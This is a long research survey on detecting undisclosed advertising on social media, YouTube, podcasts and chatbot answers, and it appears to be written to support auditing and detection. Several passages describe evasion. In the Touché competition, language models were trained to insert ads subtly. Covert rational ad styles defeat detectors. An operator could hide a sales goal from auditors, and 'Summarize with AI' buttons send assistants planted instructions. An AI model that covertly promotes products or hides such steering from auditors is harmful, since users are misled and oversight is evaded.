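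Fine-tuning helped Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, far more than rewording the prompt helped GPT-4o. Compared with GPT-4o, the fine-tuned model would miss 64 more ads but raise 467 fewer false alarms. Their AUROCs were almost the same, at 85.2% for the fine-tuned model and 85.1% for GPT-4o. Because the models answered only yes or no, AUROC here is the average of the share of ads that a model flags and the share of innocent posts that it doesn't flag. The two shares count equally, even though the dataset has seven times as many innocent posts as ads. A moderator who has to read every flagged post would much prefer the fine-tuned model because it raises fewer false alarms.

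All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and developers have released several generations since, so the zero-shot scores do not set a limit on what later models can do. Zheng and colleagues trained and tested the fine-tuned model on different posts from the same dataset, with labels from the same five students. The model may have learned those students' standards, and it might do worse on another platform or on ads written to avoid detection.

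### What the models got wrong

Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of errors by why people disagreed with the model. Of GPT-4o's 46 errors, 22 were posts it flagged without enough evidence, in some cases because they only mentioned a brand. Six of these had nothing to do with a product. The paper's examples of false alarms include a post recommending a novelist and one about a medicine, with much of the text on its drawbacks.

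The fine-tuned Qwen model made 34 errors, compared with 98 before fine-tuning. Only 6 of the 34 were flags without enough evidence. The most common error was now missing a clue, which happened 14 times, and 12 of those clues were in the comments. In another 6 cases, the model misjudged the structure of a post, for example whether it promoted one brand or compared several.

Removing either the images or the comments from the data made the fine-tuned model significantly worse. A seller can write an ordinary post about a skincare routine and put the shop's name in a comment or a picture, where a detector that reads only the main text will miss it. Zheng and colleagues found product links in images that the seller had flipped or reversed, and comments that gave shop names indirectly.

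Comments also change. If a seller adds a purchase link two days after publishing a post, a check on the first day will miss it. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend treating a post's label as something that can change. A platform or auditor would have to check the same posts repeatedly.

Sales made through private messages are even harder to detect, because an outside auditor cannot read the messages. A seller can invite readers to write for details and then send the link privately, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a common way to evade the platform's review. The invitation is itself a clue, but a seller could avoid posting one by waiting for readers to ask where to buy the product.

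Zheng and colleagues suggest that platforms also use information such as users' reports, how long people view a post, and whether it fits the author's earlier posts. The researchers could not obtain data on viewers' behaviour and, for privacy reasons, chose not to collect authors' posting histories. A platform already has both, so it could probably build a better detector than an outsider could with the same model.

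### How regulators use automated monitoring

Regulators need evidence about particular influencers as well as overall estimates. In February 2024, a European Commission press release reported that consumer authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland had checked posts by 576 influencers in a coordinated sweep. Of these, 97% published commercial content, but only one in five systematically disclosed it.

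The 80% figure includes influencers who label most ads but forget some, so it is not the share of ads that were hidden and cannot be compared directly with the Twitter estimate of 96%. The authorities used the sweep to choose cases for follow-up. They planned to investigate more than 300 influencers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Influencers face probes after EU-wide sweep* (2024).

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the advertising industry's own code, runs an automated system called Active Ad Monitoring. It collects ads from social media, search engines and other websites, and AI models pick out those that may break a rule. The ASA's experts then review these and decide what to do. By the ASA's count, the system scanned 28 million ads in 2024 and 59.6 million in 2025.

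Most of this work is easier than finding hidden ads. The system checks whether paid-for ads for products such as alcohol or weight-loss medicines follow the rules, and these are already known to be ads. With influencers, the ASA first has to decide whether a post is an ad.

The ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025) covers Instagram and TikTok in 2024. The ASA sampled 3,734 posts, videos and stories (posts that disappear after a day) from randomly selected UK influencers. An AI model set aside 1,715 of these as unlikely to be advertising. Experts reviewed the other 2,019 and judged 769 to be likely ads, of which 331 (43%) lacked adequate disclosure.

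The experts judged only 38% of the items the model flagged for review to be ads, so the human review removed many false alarms. The report describes no similar check of the 1,715 items the model set aside. Hidden ads are more likely than labelled ones to be among them, because a label makes an ad easy to recognise. If 5% of those items were hidden ads, the share of ads without adequate disclosure would rise from 43% to 49%.

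The reviewers also looked outside the post for known relationships between influencers and brands, information in account biographies, and disclosures of the same campaign elsewhere. They checked for affiliate links, which pay the influencer a commission on sales. These clues are better evidence of a commercial relationship than enthusiastic wording, but the ASA still described the items as "likely" ads.

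The ASA leaves enforcement decisions to people. In its description of its monitoring, it says AI systems "cannot make the careful judgements required to regulate advertising effectively". The ASA's experts receive weekly lists that explain each suspected problem. In the 2023 Instagram experiment, similar explanations made volunteers more likely to agree with the model. The ASA could check whether this happens to its experts by having some of them judge a sample without the explanations.

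The monitoring led to 68 formal rulings in 2025, or 23% of the total, according to The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year*. The same article credits the system with getting 22,383 ads amended or removed, but ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* gives that figure for all of the regulator's work, including complaints from the public. (CAP, the Committee of Advertising Practice, writes the code.) None of these figures measures how many hidden ads the system misses.

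The ASA's most recent check of influencers, *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026), concentrated on travel, where the 2024 results had been poor. It covers 531 Instagram and TikTok posts from November 2025, of which the experts classified 276 as travel ads. Only 20% of these ads had an adequate disclosure, and 69% had none. The sample was curated, so the result does not show that disclosure in general has become worse since 2024. Of 143 ads by specialist travel influencers, 50 sent readers to blogs containing affiliate links that the influencers had not disclosed upfront. A detector would have to check the blogs as well as the posts to find those links.

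## YouTube: sponsored segments marked by viewers, and links that reveal payment

The detectors described so far rely on a post's wording, its images or the account behind it. On YouTube, outsiders can also use evidence from viewers, who can mark where the sponsored part of a video begins and ends, and from the links below a video, which can show that its creator earns money when someone buys a product.

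### How SponsorBlock works

SponsorBlock is a free browser extension that skips the parts of YouTube videos in which creators promote their sponsors. It doesn't block YouTube's own ads, which ordinary ad blockers handle. Ajay Ramachandran, who maintains it, released it in July 2019.

Suppose a cookery video's presenter praises a knife company from 4:10 to 5:05. A viewer with the SponsorBlock extension clicks a button when the promotion starts and again when it ends, chooses the category "sponsor" and submits the segment. According to SponsorBlock's *How it works*, when another user opens the video, the extension looks it up in a central database, and the player jumps from 4:10 to 5:05. The segment takes effect without anyone's approval, and that user can then vote it up or down.

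When several people mark the same promotion with slightly different times, the server sends each user one version at random, favoring those with more votes. The odds depend on a square root, so each additional vote adds less than the one before. If the odds were exactly proportional to the square root of the votes, a version with 100 votes would be chosen five times as often as one with 4 votes, rather than 25 times as often. This lets a newer and perhaps more accurate version reach enough people to collect votes of its own.

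Bad submissions disappear quickly if users notice them. According to SponsorBlock's *FAQ*, the extension stops showing a segment once its score falls to −2, but the segment stays in the public database. Trusted volunteers, called VIPs, can remove a segment immediately or lock a correct one so that downvotes have no effect. They can also lock a popular video on release to keep out spam.

SponsorBlock's *VIP Guide* has separate procedures for honest mistakes and abuse. A VIP can send a warning to someone who keeps choosing the wrong category, and that person cannot submit again until they have spoken to a moderator. People who deliberately submit bad segments get a shadowban, which hides their segments from everyone but themselves, so they may not notice it.

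As far as SponsorBlock's maintainers know, people mark the segments. The project uses a neural network called NeuralBlock, but only to help moderators find incorrect sponsor segments in English-language videos.

### How many people use it, and how accurate it is

In August 2026, the browser stores listed more than 2,000,000 SponsorBlock users on Chrome and 747,487 on Firefox, according to Make Influence's *SponsorBlock and Sponsor-Skip Extensions* (2026), a guide for advertisers. SponsorBlock's own listing showed 707,309 Firefox users in December 2025. SponsorBlock has also reported nearly 17.8 million submitted segments, including introductions, reminders to subscribe and other things that people like to skip.

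No independent study appears to have measured how many of the sponsor marks are correct, or what share of sponsored segments are marked. The votes don't measure either. A user who loses part of a video to a badly timed skip will probably notice and vote against it, but users can't vote on a promotion that nobody has marked. Coverage is probably best for popular channels, whose new videos soon reach someone willing to mark them. To measure coverage, researchers would have to watch a random sample of videos in full and compare their own notes with the database.

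### Most marked segments are openly announced

SponsorBlock's *Guidelines* define a sponsor segment as a promotion for which the creator receives money or free products. A separate category covers unpaid recommendations of things the creator likes. Viewers cannot see the contract, so they usually have to rely on the creator to disclose a sponsorship. If the creator hides the payment, viewers are likely to choose the unpaid category or mark nothing.

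*ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often these sponsorships are disclosed. The researchers used SponsorBlock to find advertising on channels likely to reach teenagers, and kept only segments with more upvotes than downvotes. Of the 3,360 videos in their dataset, which came from 939 channels, 1,529 (45.5%) lacked YouTube's "Includes paid promotion" label. But only 515 videos (about 15%) were flagged as undisclosed advertising, meaning that they had no label and no disclosure in the transcript or description. In roughly a thousand videos without the label, the creator therefore seems to have mentioned the sponsor in speech or writing.

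The 15% figure is rough because GPT-5.4 assigned the flags and the researchers reviewed only samples of them. When a second model labelled 504 of the videos, its set of legal flags matched GPT-5.4's exactly for 44.4% of them. The largest disagreements concerned misleading claims and inadequate disclosure. The dataset also leaves out videos whose descriptions had no working link to a page, so it probably misses some of the best-hidden promotions.

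SponsorBlock therefore succeeds mainly at locating ads that creators have announced, which shows little about how well viewers can expose concealed ones. A regulator could still use it to find videos worth checking. A regulator that relied on YouTube's label alone would have missed nearly half of this collection.

### Training classifiers on marked segments

The Twitter researchers had only disclosed ads and unusually casual posts to work with. SponsorBlock's database contains many promotions, and the rest of each video contains ordinary speech by the same person. Xenova's *Sponsorblock ML*, a free program, uses both. Its language model picks out passages in a video's transcript that look like sponsorships, other promotions or reminders to subscribe. A second classifier then assigns a probability to each category.

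Xenova's documentation explains how to measure the program's accuracy but gives no scores. It also explains how to list the passages that only the model flagged and those that only viewers marked in the database. Either the model or the viewers may be wrong, so someone has to watch the video to find out.

Classifiers trained on such data may also learn which companies sponsor videos instead of what a promotion sounds like. They could then do well on familiar sponsors and miss new ones. Bertaglia and colleagues put different channels in their training and test sets, but many of the same advertisers appeared in both. By one competitor's count, 70.4% of the test videos promoted an advertiser that was also in the labelled data. The Twitter researchers had deleted brand names to avoid this problem.

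Viewers had already marked the ads used in the ChildSafeAds task, so competitors' systems had to identify what each segment was selling and flag possible legal problems. In all four of the systems described in detail, reading the advertiser's web page helped mainly with identifying the product and little with flagging legal problems. A transcript and an advertiser's page may therefore be enough to establish what a segment promotes.

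A general language model can look for ads without any training examples. Kok-Shun and Chan (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for Sponsored Ad Detection and Keyword Extraction in YouTube Videos*, gave GPT-4o 421 transcripts from six educational channels, with a prompt that began "Find the ad." The model reported ads in 45% of the transcripts that YouTube generated automatically and 57% of those that people wrote. Kok-Shun and Chan checked a small sample by hand but published no precision or recall. The difference between the two rates could come from the quality of the transcripts, the choice of videos or mistakes by GPT-4o. Comparing the results with SponsorBlock's marks would have been an easy first check.

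Researchers at Spotify did publish scores, for podcasts. In *Detecting Extraneous Content in Podcasts*, Reddy, Yu and colleagues (2021) looked for ads, promotions of other podcasts, social media links and similar material. To find likely examples, they calculated what share of the audience was still listening at each second of an episode. A temporary dip suggested that people had skipped something, so annotators read the transcript from a minute before the dip to 90 seconds after it. By skipping, listeners unknowingly marked ads for Spotify, much as SponsorBlock's users mark them for each other.

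The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, the early language model Bertaglia and colleagues had used for Instagram, to classify each sentence with the previous one as context. Its F1 was 0.940 on the short written descriptions of episodes and 0.769 on transcripts of the audio, where recall was 87.0% and precision was 69.0%. Ads in descriptions often come in a block at the end, whereas spoken ads can contain many sentences that don't look like advertising on their own. The transcription software also made mistakes.

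The 69% precision depends on which passages the researchers annotated. They chose passages around dips, so about 24% of the sentences were extraneous. The scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 12% of the other sentences. If only 5% of the sentences in a complete episode were extraneous, the same error rates would give a precision of about 27%.

Reddy and colleagues improved the classifier by having it label thousands more dips and then training it on those labels. Together with some smoothing across neighbouring sentences, this raised accuracy on individual sentences from 90.9% to 97.0%. The improvement is real, but accuracy still overstates how well the classifier works, because always answering "not extraneous" would have been right for about 76% of the annotated sentences. Third parties would struggle to copy the method because only the platform has the listening data.

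### Links that show a commission

Some promotions leave evidence of payment in the video's description, such as an affiliate link, which is a web address that identifies the creator who posted it. When a viewer buys something through the link, the shop pays the creator a share of the sale through an affiliate marketing company. The link can reveal this arrangement even if the creator never mentions the product in a promotional tone.

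Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty (2018), in *Endorsements on Social Media*, used affiliate links to measure disclosure. They wanted a random sample of videos, since keyword searches and YouTube's recommendations would favour certain kinds. Every video has an eleven-character identifier, so they generated the first five characters at random and used YouTube's search service to find videos whose identifiers began that way. They collected about 500,000 videos, and 2.1 million posts from the image-sharing site Pinterest, then searched the text of those with affiliate links for disclosures.

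Only about 10% of the affiliate content on either site had any disclosure, and 1.82% of the affiliate videos had the kind of explanation the FTC recommends, such as a statement that the creator earns a commission from purchases. Most of the SponsorBlock videos, by contrast, had some disclosure. The two samples are years apart and cover different kinds of advertising, but the difference suggests that checking links can reveal many of the promotions that creators do not disclose.

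AdIntuition, a browser extension, turned this method into a warning for viewers. Swart, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Is This An Ad?*, designed it to check the description of each YouTube video as the page loads. It follows every link through any redirects, so a shortened address does not hide the destination, and looks for three clues:

- **Known affiliate links** match a list of address patterns that Mathur and colleagues had compiled from affiliate marketing companies.
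- **Tracking parameters** are labels at the end of a web address that tell a site where its visitors came from. In "utm_source=affiliate", for example, the label suggests an affiliate campaign.
- **Coupon codes** give the viewer a discount and can tell the shop which creator sent the customer.

If AdIntuition finds a known affiliate link, it displays a pink banner saying that the video contains affiliate marketing. The other two clues are less certain, so for those it shows a yellow or orange banner with the word "suspected".

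To find coupon codes, the researchers trained a classifier on 177 sentences with codes and 1,000 other sentences from video descriptions. It scores each sentence by counting its words and giving each one a weight. For example, "code" strongly raises the score and "video" does not. The classifier found 93.8% of 129 sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand as containing codes.

The researchers then released the extension to the public, and 472 people downloaded it during the summer of 2019. These users watched 60,835 videos, and the researchers confirmed affiliate marketing in 6,071 of those viewings, or 10%. In the earlier random sample, only 1.2% of videos had any of the three clues. At the same false positive rate, a larger share of flagged videos would therefore be false alarms in a survey of random videos than in a tool for people watching popular ones.

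The 6,071 viewings covered 4,494 different videos. The table shows how many of these had each clue (some had more than one) and how the researchers checked the less certain ones.

| Clue | Share of affiliate videos | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Known affiliate link | 71.7% | Already on the list of known patterns |
| Tracking parameter | 14.3% | 21 of 28 common websites had an active affiliate programme |
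| Coupon code | 29.0% | 81.2% of flagged codes were real, leaving out unclear cases |

The coupon classifier's 93.8% is recall and its 81.2% is precision, so the two cannot be compared. Swart and colleagues call both true positive rates and conclude that the classifier did slightly worse on real videos. They could not calculate recall for the public trial because, to protect users' privacy, the extension recorded only the videos it had flagged.

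Tracking parameters do not reliably show that a link is paid, because a website with an affiliate programme may also use them in links for which it pays nobody. The most common source label in the trial was "youtube", which a company might use just to count visitors. Only a third of the links with tracking parameters contained a word that suggests payment more clearly, such as "affiliate", "paid" or "referral".

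Known affiliate links are much better evidence because they exist to pay commission. They can also reveal promotions that viewers miss. In a diary study of AdIntuition, nine of the eleven participants saw its banners and wrote entries. In 26% of the entries, they were surprised to learn that a video had affiliate marketing. One participant wrote that the sponsorship was "very subtle" and that they hadn't noticed it while watching, so SponsorBlock's volunteers would probably have missed it too.

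Even a genuine link shows only that the creator can earn a commission on a product, which they might have recommended anyway. Some creators may also paste links to their camera equipment under every video, whatever it is about.

### Payment without a link

An advertiser can evade AdIntuition by paying a fixed fee and leaving out the link and code. Swart and colleagues chose affiliate marketing because other kinds of sponsorship leave no comparable evidence that outsiders can check. The advertiser loses an easy way to count sales, but that may matter less to a company that mainly wants people to remember its name. A creator could also read a discount code aloud and leave it out of the description, which is the only place the extension checks.

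Shopping inside YouTube may remove outside links even if nobody intends to hide payment. YouTube's chief executive wrote in an annual letter for 2026 that viewers would soon be able to buy a recommended product without leaving the app. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube creators in 35 markets to earn shopping commissions by year-end* that the company's programme for paying creators commission on sales is due to reach 35 markets by the end of the year. A tool that looks for links to other sites would miss sales made inside the app, although it might be able to read YouTube's product tags instead.

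YouTube has better evidence than outsiders, at least for sales through its own programme, because it has to know whom to pay. In September 2026, it announced that it would start automatically detecting and labelling undisclosed brand deals in the coming months (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose*). There will be a way to override mistaken labels. Deals made privately between a brand and a creator will be harder for YouTube to confirm, since it may have little more evidence of them than an outsider does.

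### Ads that shift the timestamps

SponsorBlock doesn't need a link, but its marks work only if each moment in the video comes at the same timestamp for every viewer. In June 2024, SponsorBlock reported that YouTube was experimenting with server-side ad injection, which adds YouTube's own ads to the video stream before it reaches the viewer, rather than sending them separately as before.

In the cookery video, a 30-second ad at the start would move the knife promotion from 4:10–5:05 to 4:40–5:35. The extension would still skip from 4:10 to 5:05, so the viewer would miss 30 seconds of cooking and then see the last 30 seconds of the promotion. If they marked the promotion again, their times would be wrong for everyone without the ad.

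SponsorBlock responded by rejecting submissions from affected browsers. This kept bad times out of the database but did not fix the skips for people in the test. An extension could correct the times if it knew when each inserted ad began and how long it lasted, but it would have to get this information from YouTube's player. Asked about YouTube's change, Google told Gizmodo (2024) that it was improving the performance and reliability of ads and videos, and that people with ad blockers might have a worse experience.

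Sponsored segments may also start to vary. YouTube's *New ways for creators to earn more with brand partnerships* (2025) announced slots that let creators replace a sponsor's segment with another sponsor's after the first deal ends. Creators may eventually be able to sell the same slot to different brands in different countries. YouTube planned to start testing with a small group in early 2026, and the marketing agency Viral Nation describes the pilot as invitation-only.

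If a creator replaced a 55-second segment with one lasting 80 seconds, the old mark would end too early and every later mark would be 25 seconds too early. SponsorBlock's moderators have a tool for videos that change after upload. It clears the old marks so that users can submit new ones, which works when everyone gets the new version. If viewers in Germany and Brazil had segments of different lengths at the same time, the database would need separate marks for each country.

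Podcasts have a similar problem. Reddy and colleagues found nothing extraneous in 38.4% of the dips in listening they annotated. Many of these dips came at the start of an episode, where people skip the introduction, but in others listeners were probably skipping an ad that was missing from the transcript. Podcast companies can insert ads separately from the main recording, so a classifier that reads one transcript cannot find every ad that listeners hear.

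Some sponsorships can't be cut out because they run through the whole video, as when a presenter uses the sponsor's knife throughout a recipe. Under SponsorBlock's guidelines, users should then label the whole video and leave the creator's disclosure in place, because viewers need to know about the possible bias. Another label covers videos about a product, service or place to which the creator received free or subsidised access. Users can apply either label only if they know about the arrangement.

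### Why marks do not carry over to chatbot answers

A SponsorBlock mark consists of a video's identifier and the start and end times of a segment. It is useful because many people watch the same video. But an AI assistant writes a new answer for each user, based on the question, the earlier conversation, anything stored in memory and some randomness in word choice. If one user marks a paragraph as an ad, the next user will probably never receive that paragraph, and their answer may promote the same product elsewhere or not at all.

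Voting would also be less useful for chatbot answers. A SponsorBlock user who doubts a mark can watch the segment and correct it. Chatbot users could vote on a shared transcript, but they would be judging whether it sounds promotional, as the Instagram annotators did. If they asked the assistant the same question, they would get a different answer, which might name another brand by chance.

If an operator inserts the same advertising text or affiliate link into many users' answers, an extension could recognise it from a shared list. The list could also include the pre-filled prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, because each button sends every visitor's assistant the same instruction. An operator could avoid the list by having the model write a new ad each time and by recording sales through users' accounts instead of links. A sales goal in the system prompt can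 also influence answers without adding any fixed text for the extension to match.

### What donated conversations could recover

Users could give auditors copies of their conversations instead of marking individual answers. With enough answers to similar questions, auditors could measure how often an assistant names a particular hotel chain, for example, and test whether that rate differs from the normal rate by more than chance would explain.

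Donated conversations come from real accounts, with real memories and histories, so they can reveal promotion aimed only at certain customers, which auditors' own questions might miss. An operator that recognised an auditor's account could also switch off the sales goal for it, but this is harder when any customer might be a donor.

The auditor would still need to know the normal rate. They could compare answers from before and after a suspected advertising deal, although the operator may have changed the model in the meantime. They could also compare assistants from two companies that use the same model, but the companies' customers may ask different things. Volunteers could reduce this difference by asking both assistants an agreed question on the same day.

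The way people donate can distort the results. Suppose an assistant names the chain in 30% of its answers about hotels, with no hidden goal, and users are three times as likely to donate an answer that names it because they suspect advertising. The chain will then appear in

(0.30 × 3) / (0.30 × 3 + 0.70) = 0.56

or 56% of the donated answers. An auditor who compared this with a true normal rate of 30% would see strong evidence of a hidden goal that does not exist. More donations would make the estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to 30%.

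An extension that collected every conversation automatically would avoid this bias, but it would also collect what people tell assistants about their health, debts and relationships. AdIntuition protected privacy by recording only flagged videos, so nobody could tell how many ads it had missed. A chatbot extension could perhaps keep counts on the user's own device and report only those, for example that the user asked about hotels twelve times and the assistant named the chain five times. Auditors would have the total number of answers as well as the number of suspicious ones. But without the text, they could not run a better detector on the conversations later or see whether the assistant had exploited a customer's shortage of money.

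Auditors would also have to guard against fake conversations, which a competitor might submit to make an assistant look biased. SponsorBlock can leave much of this work to its users, because anyone can open the video and check a mark. Since a donated chat has no public original, auditors would need proof of where it came from, such as a recording made by the extension, or would have to give more weight to patterns that appear across many unconnected donors.

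## Chatbot answers with inserted advertisements: the Webis experiments

Readers often overlook advertisements that a language model has worked into an answer, according to *A User Study on the Acceptance of Native Advertising in Generative IR* (Zelch, Hagen and Potthast, 2024), which tested them on generated search results. But such ads aren't always subtle. In a 2023 pilot study, Zelch and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and YouChat to insert ads into search results. *Git Gud at Touché* (Kamani, Taqi and colleagues, 2025) describes those ads as either irrelevant or jarring.

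The user study's three researchers belong to Webis, a group from several German universities that has since worked on an ad blocker for chatbot answers. Ordinary ad blockers stop the browser from loading an advertising company's files or contacting its servers. This doesn't help when the ad is part of the answer, so the new blocker has to recognise an ad from its words. To train and test one, the researchers inserted ads themselves, so they knew where each ad began and ended.

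### The 2024 collection

Schmidt and colleagues started with 4,868 search queries on ten commercial subjects, such as banking, cars and holidays. They sent each query twice to YouChat and twice to Microsoft Copilot, and kept the 11,303 English answers that had four to twelve sentences. With GPT-4's help, they also listed 100 products or brands for each subject, with qualities to praise. GPT-4 then worked a suitable product into an existing answer. The researchers kept the result only if the ad had changed a single sentence, which left 6,041 answers with ads. (*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, a later Webis paper, gives 6,401, but this looks like a slip, because the whole collection has 17,344 answers.)

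To detect the ads, Schmidt and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, MiniLM and MPNet, on pairs of neighbouring sentences. One sentence in each pair appeared either with an ad or as the search engine had written it. The models learned to tell whether two sentences would follow each other in an ad-free answer. The researchers kept all the ads for a product in the same part of the data, so a detector couldn't pass the test by recognizing product names from its training.

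On the main test set, MiniLM had 99% precision and 91% recall, and MPNet had 98% and 97%. Three general models did much worse as zero-shot judges. GPT-4 had 48% precision and 77% recall, Mistral-7B had 42% and 49%, and Alpaca had 36% and 54%. About 35% of the answers in the collection contained ads, so flagging answers at random would have given a precision of about 35%, barely below Alpaca's. All three models date from 2023, and the scores are little evidence of what a current model could do.

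Some of GPT-4's false alarms were reasonable. Three annotators reviewed 50 of them, mixed with 50 ads that GPT-4 had missed, without knowing which were which. For 26 of the 50 false alarms, most annotators agreed with GPT-4 that the answer contained advertising. Search engines sometimes base an answer on a company's website and copy its tone. One answer in the collection explained how JetBlue Vacations makes it easier for travellers to book flights and hotels, although the researchers had not inserted an ad. The label "no ad" therefore means only that the researchers inserted none, and it would have been the same if JetBlue had paid for the mention.

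The annotators also recognised 47 of the 50 ads that GPT-4 had missed. However, they knew they were looking for advertising, and someone focused on booking a holiday might notice fewer of the ads.

The two fine-tuned detectors were less precise on unfamiliar subjects. When Schmidt and colleagues trained them on nine subjects and tested them on the tenth, MiniLM's precision fell to 73% for holidays and 76% for healthcare, while MPNet's was 84% and 88%. Recall stayed at 89% or higher for every subject. Nearly all the ads they missed were closely related to the user's query, such as an ad for PNC's Virtual Wallet in an answer to "pnc online".

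The detectors had also learned to recognize phrasing typical of GPT-4. When the product had no natural connection to the answer, GPT-4 often introduced the ad with "for those who" (399 cases) or "alternatively" (54 cases). Schmidt and colleagues warned that their results applied only to GPT-4's style of advertising at the time and to the prompt they had used.

### A competition in hiding and finding ads

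Other teams tested this in 2025 at Touché, an annual series of competitions in which researchers submit programs for a shared task. In one half of the ad task, teams wrote answers that advertised a given product as inconspicuously as possible. In the other half, they tried to detect ads in answers they had not seen before.

*Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a new collection that the organisers built for the tests. It had 9,062 queries and answers from four search engines: Brave, Copilot, Perplexity and You.com. Six language models, rather than GPT-4 alone, inserted products taken from real sponsored search results into the answers. The organisers fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer language model, on this collection to detect the advertisements. The detector had 95.3% precision and 97.9% recall on their own test answers. The teams could not use it while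 preparing their entries.

Each entry in the writing half consisted of 367 answers to 100 queries, according to the organisers' slides (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues (2025), in *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025*). The evasion score was the miss rate of the organisers' detector (one minus recall). The table shows each team's best entry.

| Team | How it wrote the ads | Ads caught | Evasion score |
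|---|---|---|---|
| Jadavpur University | Trained a model to write the answer and a subtle ad together | 72.1% | 0.279 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Rewrote a finished answer ten times and kept the version that its own detector rated least likely to contain an ad | 85.8% | 0.142 |
| Habib University | Added a sentence to a finished answer and tried again if its own detector noticed | 91.0% | 0.090 |
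| Organisers' baseline | Added a stock sentence that began "For those interested in" | 99.6% | 0.004 |

*IU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. The team had Mistral-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, write several answers to each query, all promoting the same product. A second copy of Mistral-7B rated how obvious the promotion was, from 0 to 1. The team then paired the subtlest answer with the most obvious one and trained the model, for only 30 steps, to prefer the subtle version. The organisers' detector still caught nearly three-quarters of the ads.

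Kiesel and colleagues read up to 100 answers from each entry to find out why some ads went undetected. In 20 cases, the product was almost the same as the subject of the question, such as a PlayStation 4 console in an answer about playing PS4 games online. Other ads had selling points scattered through the answer, or began with a phrase like "in addition" that tied them to the previous sentence.

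Some ads went undetected because they didn't work as ads. In another 20 answers, the product was something general, such as "health insurance plan", and the model attributed its good qualities to something else. These answers raised the teams' evasion scores, but no advertiser would pay for them.

The false alarms give some idea of what the organisers' detector had learned. It often flagged sentences with bold type or headings, which partly explains its lower precision (82%) on the Carnegie Mellon team's answers. It also flagged 13 ad-free answers that contained the verb "consider" and 8 that were simply very positive.

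### Near-perfect detectors on unfamiliar ads

For the detection half, teams trained their detectors mainly on the 2024 collection, then ran them on 6,748 answers from the new collection, 2,055 of which contained ads. The best detector, again from Jadavpur University, had an F1 of 0.773, with 78.8% precision and 75.8% recall. In the team's own tests on the older data, its detectors had scored between 0.99 and 1.00.

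The Habib University team also did worse in the competition than its own results had suggested. Kamani and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.995 for their best detector and concluded that it worked even when ads were carefully blended into the text, but their best competition entry scored 0.639. Its precision was still high, at 98.3%, but it found only 47.3% of the ads.

A detector that flagged every answer would have had an F1 of 0.467. Eight of the sixteen entries, some of them the organisers' simple baselines, did no better. One entry, based on the general model Llama 3.1, flagged only two of the 6,748 answers.

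A high score on one collection is therefore weak evidence of a high score on the next. The competition doesn't show what caused the fall, because the old and new answers differed in their search engines, their products, the models that wrote the ads and the instructions those models received.

### Changing the style of the advertisement

*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* separated two of these changes. The study used the published version of the 2025 collection, which has 44,727 answers, 13,996 of them with ads. It trained seven detectors on part of the collection, then had language models rewrite the ads in the 1,904 test answers that contained them in different ways. The product, the question and the original answer stayed the same.

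The Webis researchers combined two distinctions from marketing research to get four styles of ad. An overt ad tries to attract attention, while a covert one might mention the product as one option among several. An emotional ad appeals to feelings such as joy or fear, and a rational one gives reasons such as price or battery life. For example, if an answer about last-minute trips had to promote a company called FUN Flights, an overt emotional ad might promise the thrill of waking up beside the sea tomorrow. A covert rational ad might list FUN Flights among places to compare fares and mention that it allows free changes.

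For the covert rational style, the researchers told the model to name the product but hide that it was promoting anything. They also banned several openings, including "consider" and "for those", which had given away earlier ads. The paper cites marketing studies in which people often responded more favourably to covert ads than to overt ones.

The researchers produced each of the four styles twice, once with the models that had written the training ads and once with newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick. They also gave the newer models the original instructions, which brought the total to nine new test sets. All nine contained the same ad-free answers, so a detector's false positive rate was the same on each set and the researchers could compare recall directly.

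| Detector | What it reads at once | Original test ads | Newer models, original instructions | Newer models, covert rational ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Two sentences | 93.8% | 87.1% | 62.7% |
| MPNet | Two sentences | 92.6% | 89.7% | 59.2% |
| ModernBERT, sentence version | Two sentences | 97.7% | 96.2% | 80.8% |
| BERT, token version | Whole answer | 98.3% | 97.9% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, token version | Whole answer | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
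| Random forest | Words in one sentence | 91.4% | 72.1% | 43.0% |
| Support vector machine | Words in one sentence | 81.2% | 70.3% | 50.8% |

An ad's style affected detection more than the model that wrote it. MiniLM's recall fell from 93.8% to 87.1% when only the models changed, and to 70.9% when the original models wrote covert rational ads. The random forest's recall fell to 72.1% and 46.1%, respectively. When both the models and the style changed, the random forest missed about 1,085 of the 1,904 ads, while the token version of ModernBERT missed about 21.

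Covert ads were harder to detect than overt ones in nearly every comparison. Rational ads were usually harder to detect than emotional ones, perhaps because telling an emotional story requires extra vocabulary. For most of the larger detectors, overt emotional ads were even easier to detect than the ads in the original test. An advertiser who wants to avoid detection should therefore give an unemotional, factual reason to buy the product, much as an honest adviser would.

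### Why the token classifier held up

The two token classifiers label every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer as part of the product's name, part of the advertiser's name, other advertising text, or none of these. They had to learn exactly which words belonged to an ad, while the sentence classifiers learned only whether a pair of sentences contained one.

The paper suggests that token classifiers do better because they process the whole answer and can relate each word to all the others, such as a favourable adjective in one place to a product name in another. A random forest uses only which words occur in a sentence. If the ad says that FUN Flights allows free changes, each word could easily come from an ordinary travel answer, so the forest has little evidence that the sentence is an ad.

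The results for ModernBERT support this explanation. The version that classifies sentence pairs detected 80.8% of the hardest ads, and the version that classifies tokens detected 98.9%, although the two start from closely related models. BERT, which is several years older, also did better as a token classifier than ModernBERT did on sentence pairs. So the difference cannot come only from using a larger or newer model.

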